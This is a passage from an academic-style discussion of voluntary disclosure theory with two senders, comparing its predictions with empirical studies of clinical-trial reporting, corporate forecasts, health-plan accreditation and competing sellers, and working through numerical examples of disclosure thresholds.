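Unregulated firms probably face a net disclosure cost, since they can stay silent without penalty, so the theory of two senders also predicts that they will disclose less. Breuer and colleagues based their prediction on a different model, published by Admati and Pfleiderer in 2000, in which a firm discloses to reduce outsiders' uncertainty about it. Its peers' reports already reduce some of that uncertainty, so the firm can spend less on its own disclosure.

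The finding is similar for drug companies. American law has required them since 2007 to publish the results of most clinical trials within a year, but in practice disclosure was close to voluntary. According to Capkun and Wang's *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, as many as 83 per cent of results miss that deadline, and the authorities imposed no fines in the first seven years.

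Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) studied clinical trials from 2008 to 2014 in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* and found that a company was less likely to publish a result when its peers had published more results from closely related trials. The relation was stronger when more trials were competing, and weaker when the company's research was further along than its peers'. An earlier version of the paper (Capkun, Lou and colleagues, 2021) also found it stronger where disclosure gave away more to competitors. Companies sometimes abandoned a trial after related results appeared, but further tests suggested that this did not explain why they published less.

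The relation was weaker when the peers' results were worse news for the company, judged by its share price, which fits the theory less well. In the uniform example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, public news in either direction discourages a lone sender by a similar amount. If the judge starts at even odds, he shows results that move her belief above 0.518. Measured by the belief a result would produce from even odds, this threshold rises to 0.533 if earlier news has moved her belief to 0.7, and to 0.542 if it has moved her belief to 0.3. Bad news therefore discourages him slightly more than good news. However, a company's share price may fall because a rival's drug works, so bad news in the study may not be comparable to bad news in the model.

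Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, studied what companies do after the regulator approves a rival's promising drug. The exact date of approval is hard to predict, so she could compare diseases before and after an approval with those where none had occurred. An approval made other companies 13 per cent less likely to report their trial results (within two years of completion, according to the UCLA Anderson Review).

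Kao attributes the fall mainly to secrecy, because published results can help competitors or make a patent easier to challenge. A new rival therefore probably raises the cost of disclosing. But the regulator also publishes a summary of an approved drug's trial findings, so an approval adds public evidence as well as competition, and the 13 per cent fall may reflect both.

### When one firm's openness puts pressure on others

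Other researchers have found that disclosure spreads from one firm to another. Lin, Mao and Wang, in *Institutional Ownership, Peer Pressure and Voluntary Disclosures*, used the cut-off between two American share indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. Companies just above and just below the cut-off are about the same size, but index funds hold far more of the shares of those just below it, because they are among the largest companies in their index.

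These funds want public information, and earlier research had found that companies just below the cut-off issue more forecasts. Lin and colleagues found that the industry peers of those companies then became 5.62 per cent more likely to issue forecasts, and issued 7.44 per cent more of them, than the industry peers of companies just above the cut-off. The effect was larger among peers that needed outside finance, which suggests that they were competing for capital. The index changed who owned the companies below the cut-off as well as how much they disclosed, so the percentages do not isolate the peers' response to those companies' forecasts.

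Seo (2021), in *Peer effects in corporate disclosure decisions*, found that disclosures by industry peers lead a firm to disclose, especially if it depends on external finance. Matsumoto, Serfling and Shaikh (2017), in *Geographic Peer Effects in Management Earnings Forecasts*, found a similar pattern among firms in the same area. They used instrumental variables to try to isolate changes in neighbours' forecasts that do not come from shared local conditions.

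*Peer Effects and Disclosure Timing* (Truong, 2023) uses a threshold in the American rules on reporting deadlines and finds that a firm announces its earnings early when a peer does. The likely reason is competition for investors' attention. *Disclosure Spillovers Through ESG Ratings* (Keeve) studies the United Kingdom's 2017 requirement that firms publish their gender pay gaps. Firms not covered by the rule became more likely to publish theirs if their environmental, social and governance ratings were similar to those of regulated firms. Similarity in ratings mattered more than similarity in market value.

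In most of these cases, a silent firm may lose capital, attention or its standing in a ranking because others have disclosed. In the two-sender theory, by contrast, the penalty for silence is fixed, and Ray's disclosures affect Paul only by changing what Paul expects the judge to believe. In the uniform example, raising that penalty only slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.112, would lower Paul's threshold as much as Ray's presence does.

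Seo suggests that peers' disclosures may also reduce a manager's uncertainty about the industry and so make his own information more precise. In the uniform example, we can represent this as a higher chance that Paul has a result. When disclosing costs 0.1, Ray's presence raises Paul's threshold by 0.013, but an increase in Paul's chance of having a result from 50 to about 55 per cent would cancel that out. Disclosures could then look like complements even though disclosing is costly.

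### Health plans and restaurants

A single market can show both positive and negative relationships between competition and disclosure. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* studied American health maintenance organisations, insurers that restrict which doctors their members can see. From 1991, these insurers could apply for inspection by the independent National Committee for Quality Assurance. Applying cost $10,000, and preparing for the inspection cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, 36 per cent of plans, covering 69 per cent of patients, had applied.

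Each additional competitor made a plan about 10 per cent less likely to make its first application at any given time. Counties with more plans usually had an earlier first application and were more likely to have at least one applicant, but less likely to have every plan apply. Jin concluded that plans used accreditation to set themselves apart from those without it.

Jin had to separate plans' responses to their competitors from the effects of shared local conditions. To do this, Jin used the fact that many plans had sister plans, which belonged to the same parent company but served other areas. A competitor's sister plans tended to make the same choice as the competitor, but conditions in the county could hardly have influenced them. Applications were complements in markets with few competitors, where a plan tended to do what the others did, and substitutes in markets with many, where it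 tended to do the opposite.

Applying was costly and plans that did not apply paid no fine, so the theory of two senders predicts that disclosures are substitutes in both kinds of market. Jin's finding counts against one possible reason for complements, which is that the first plan to apply must teach customers what accreditation means, making it cheaper for others to follow. If that were the reason, plans would be slowest to apply where many competitors could benefit, but Jin found the reverse.

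Accreditation also differs from showing a finished report, because a plan applied before it knew the outcome and the committee published refusals. It is closer to the voluntary test, where a seller has only a private belief about how well he will do. The 10 per cent figure is a correlation, and Jin warns that plans willing to disclose may have chosen to enter areas with few competitors.

Some plans may have chosen not to disclose for reasons unrelated to their rivals' disclosures. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, points out that proof of good care can attract sick people, who are expensive to insure. A good plan may prefer that these people join another plan.

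*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) presents evidence of both signalling and countersignalling among restaurants. In countersignalling, a very good seller stays silent because customers already have other reasons to think well of him, and disclosure would group him with merely good sellers who need the proof. If the best and worst restaurants may both be silent, we can't tell how much customers learn just by counting how many restaurants disclose.

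### When buyers compare products

A judge forms one belief about Shell's fault, but a customer choosing between two products forms a belief about each. The sellers can affect each other's disclosure through prices and market shares, even if what one reveals tells the customer nothing about the other's product. Three papers show how this competition can reduce disclosure.

Board's 2009 paper concerns sellers whose products differ in quality. If one seller has proved that his product is excellent, his rival may not want to prove that his own is nearly as good, because the two would then compete harder on price.

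A standard textbook model illustrates this. Every buyer prefers the better product, but the most a buyer will pay for each unit of quality varies evenly from 0 to 1. Production is free, and sellers set prices after disclosing. If one seller has proved a quality of 1 and buyers believe that his rival's quality is q, the rival earns

q(1 − q) / (4 − q)².

This is largest when q is 4/7. A rival with a quality of 0.8 earns 0.0156 if he proves it, but 0.0204 if he stays silent and buyers assume 0.5. In one equilibrium, when the rival's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, he discloses only qualities between about 0.49 and 0.65. (In another, buyers take silence to mean the worst quality and he discloses everything.)

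Here the rival responds to what the first seller proved. If the first seller had proved a quality of only 0.2, the rival would raise his profit from 0.093 to 0.171 by proving 0.8 instead of letting buyers assume 0.5. In the theory of two senders, Paul responds instead to how informative he expects Ray to be. Paul ignores Ray when there is no message cost, but the rival's problem arises even though disclosure is free.

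Levin, Peck and Ye, also in 2009, studied costly disclosure by two sellers whose products suit different customers, such as shops at opposite ends of a street. They found that the sellers disclose more when they form a cartel than when they compete. A competitor who proves that his product is better gains customers and can charge more, but he loses part of this gain when the other seller responds by cutting prices.

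Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1, with buyers spread evenly between them. Each buyer purchases from one shop, travel costs 1 per unit of distance, and buyers initially think the two products are equally good. If one shop proves that its product is worth 0.3 more than buyers assumed, its profit rises by 0.105 when the shops compete. A cartel that owns both shops would gain 0.161, provided the products are valuable enough for everyone to buy. If disclosure costs 0.13, the cartel therefore discloses but a competing shop does not.

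In this example, having a competitor discourages a shop from disclosing, but how much the competitor discloses has no effect if the shops act at the same time and their qualities are unrelated. The gain from proving a better product falls linearly as buyers' belief about the other product rises. By the averaging rule, that belief is the same on average under any disclosure policy the other shop adopts, so the expected gain is the same too. A researcher could therefore distinguish this mechanism from belief updating by holding the number of sellers fixed and changing how often one of them discloses.

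The third mechanism is a penalty for silence that shrinks as others disclose, which Kartik and colleagues find in the 2012 model of Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone. Such a penalty could arise in a contest for customers. Suppose that in the uniform example each seller has his own product and can disclose for free. Each seller receives a price equal to buyers' belief about his product, and the seller with the best disclosed result also wins a prize of 0.2. A silent seller gives up his chance at the prize, and that chance is worth less when he has more rivals.

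| Number of rivals | Disclosure threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.329 |
| 5 | 0.383 |
| 10 | 0.408 |

Without a prize, the threshold would be 0.414. The contest therefore makes sellers disclose more, but this effect weakens as more sellers enter. This may be why disclosure rose in Sheth's experiment, where adding a second sender created the contest, but could fall when a tenth plan enters a county with nine.

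In the contest, silence rather than disclosure is costly, yet disclosures are substitutes because the cost of silence is not fixed. A researcher who could measure what a silent firm loses could test whether that loss shrinks when other firms disclose.

It would also help to study firms that do not compete but whose results are informative about each other, such as two hospitals in distant cities that use the same new device. Belief updating predicts that one hospital's results affect whether the other publishes, but none of the three mechanisms based on rivalry does. For firms that share customers but whose qualities are unrelated, the mechanisms based on rivalry predict an effect and belief updating does not.

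### How close the data come to the theory

Most firms disclose evidence about their own value, while Paul and Ray both have evidence about Shell's fault. Despite this difference, IVP still applies if the firms' values are related and a manager knows nothing about a rival beyond what his own evidence suggests, because the rival's report then works like a noisy test of the manager's own firm.

The effect is weaker, though, when the sellers' evidence concerns different products. Suppose Paul and Ray are instead selling two products, and 80 per cent of the time either both work or both fail. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, each seller's threshold rises from 0.518 when he is alone to 0.522, compared with 0.531 if their evidence concerned the same product. Such a small change would be very hard to detect in company data.

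Occasionally, several firms disclose information about the value of the same firm. *Negative Peer Disclosure* (Cao, Fang and Lei, 2020) studied firms that publicise bad news about their rivals. A firm and the rival it criticises resemble Paul and Shell, since the firm wants investors to think worse of the rival and the rival wants them to think better of it. But if the firm only passes on news that the rival also has, their evidence is shared, and the theory for separate evidence does not apply.

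Shared conditions are a more serious obstacle. If investors in an industry start asking for more information, all its firms may issue more forecasts without responding to each other, and their disclosures will look like complements. The index cut-off and the reporting deadlines are useful for this reason. Shared conditions do not explain a negative relation as easily, so the German and clinical-trial results are somewhat more convincing than a simple positive correlation would be.

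The third obstacle is that researchers do not observe the net message cost. If they inferred its sign from how firms respond to each other, any response would fit the theory.

The clinical-trial study comes closest to the theory. Each company's trial produces separate, verifiable evidence, and trials of treatments for the same condition often bear on related questions. Companies had reasons to keep results from competitors, and the lack of fines suggests that hiding them cost little. The net cost of disclosing was therefore probably positive, in which case the theory predicts the negative response that the study found. The main weakness is that companies chose when to publish, so a peer's disclosure was not random. The German reform is stronger on this point because it forced some firms to disclose, but one firm's accounts are usually less informative about another firm than one trial is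 about a related trial.

Even the clinical-trial result could reflect belief updating, a wish to save on disclosure when peers have already informed investors, or competition between drugs. Fines could help to distinguish these explanations. If the fine for silence outweighed the cost of disclosing, but not by enough to make every company comply, the two-sender theory predicts that related results from peers would encourage disclosure instead of discouraging it. If companies stay silent mainly because their peers' results have reduced the benefit of publishing, a fixed fine would make them publish more often, but related results would still discourage them.
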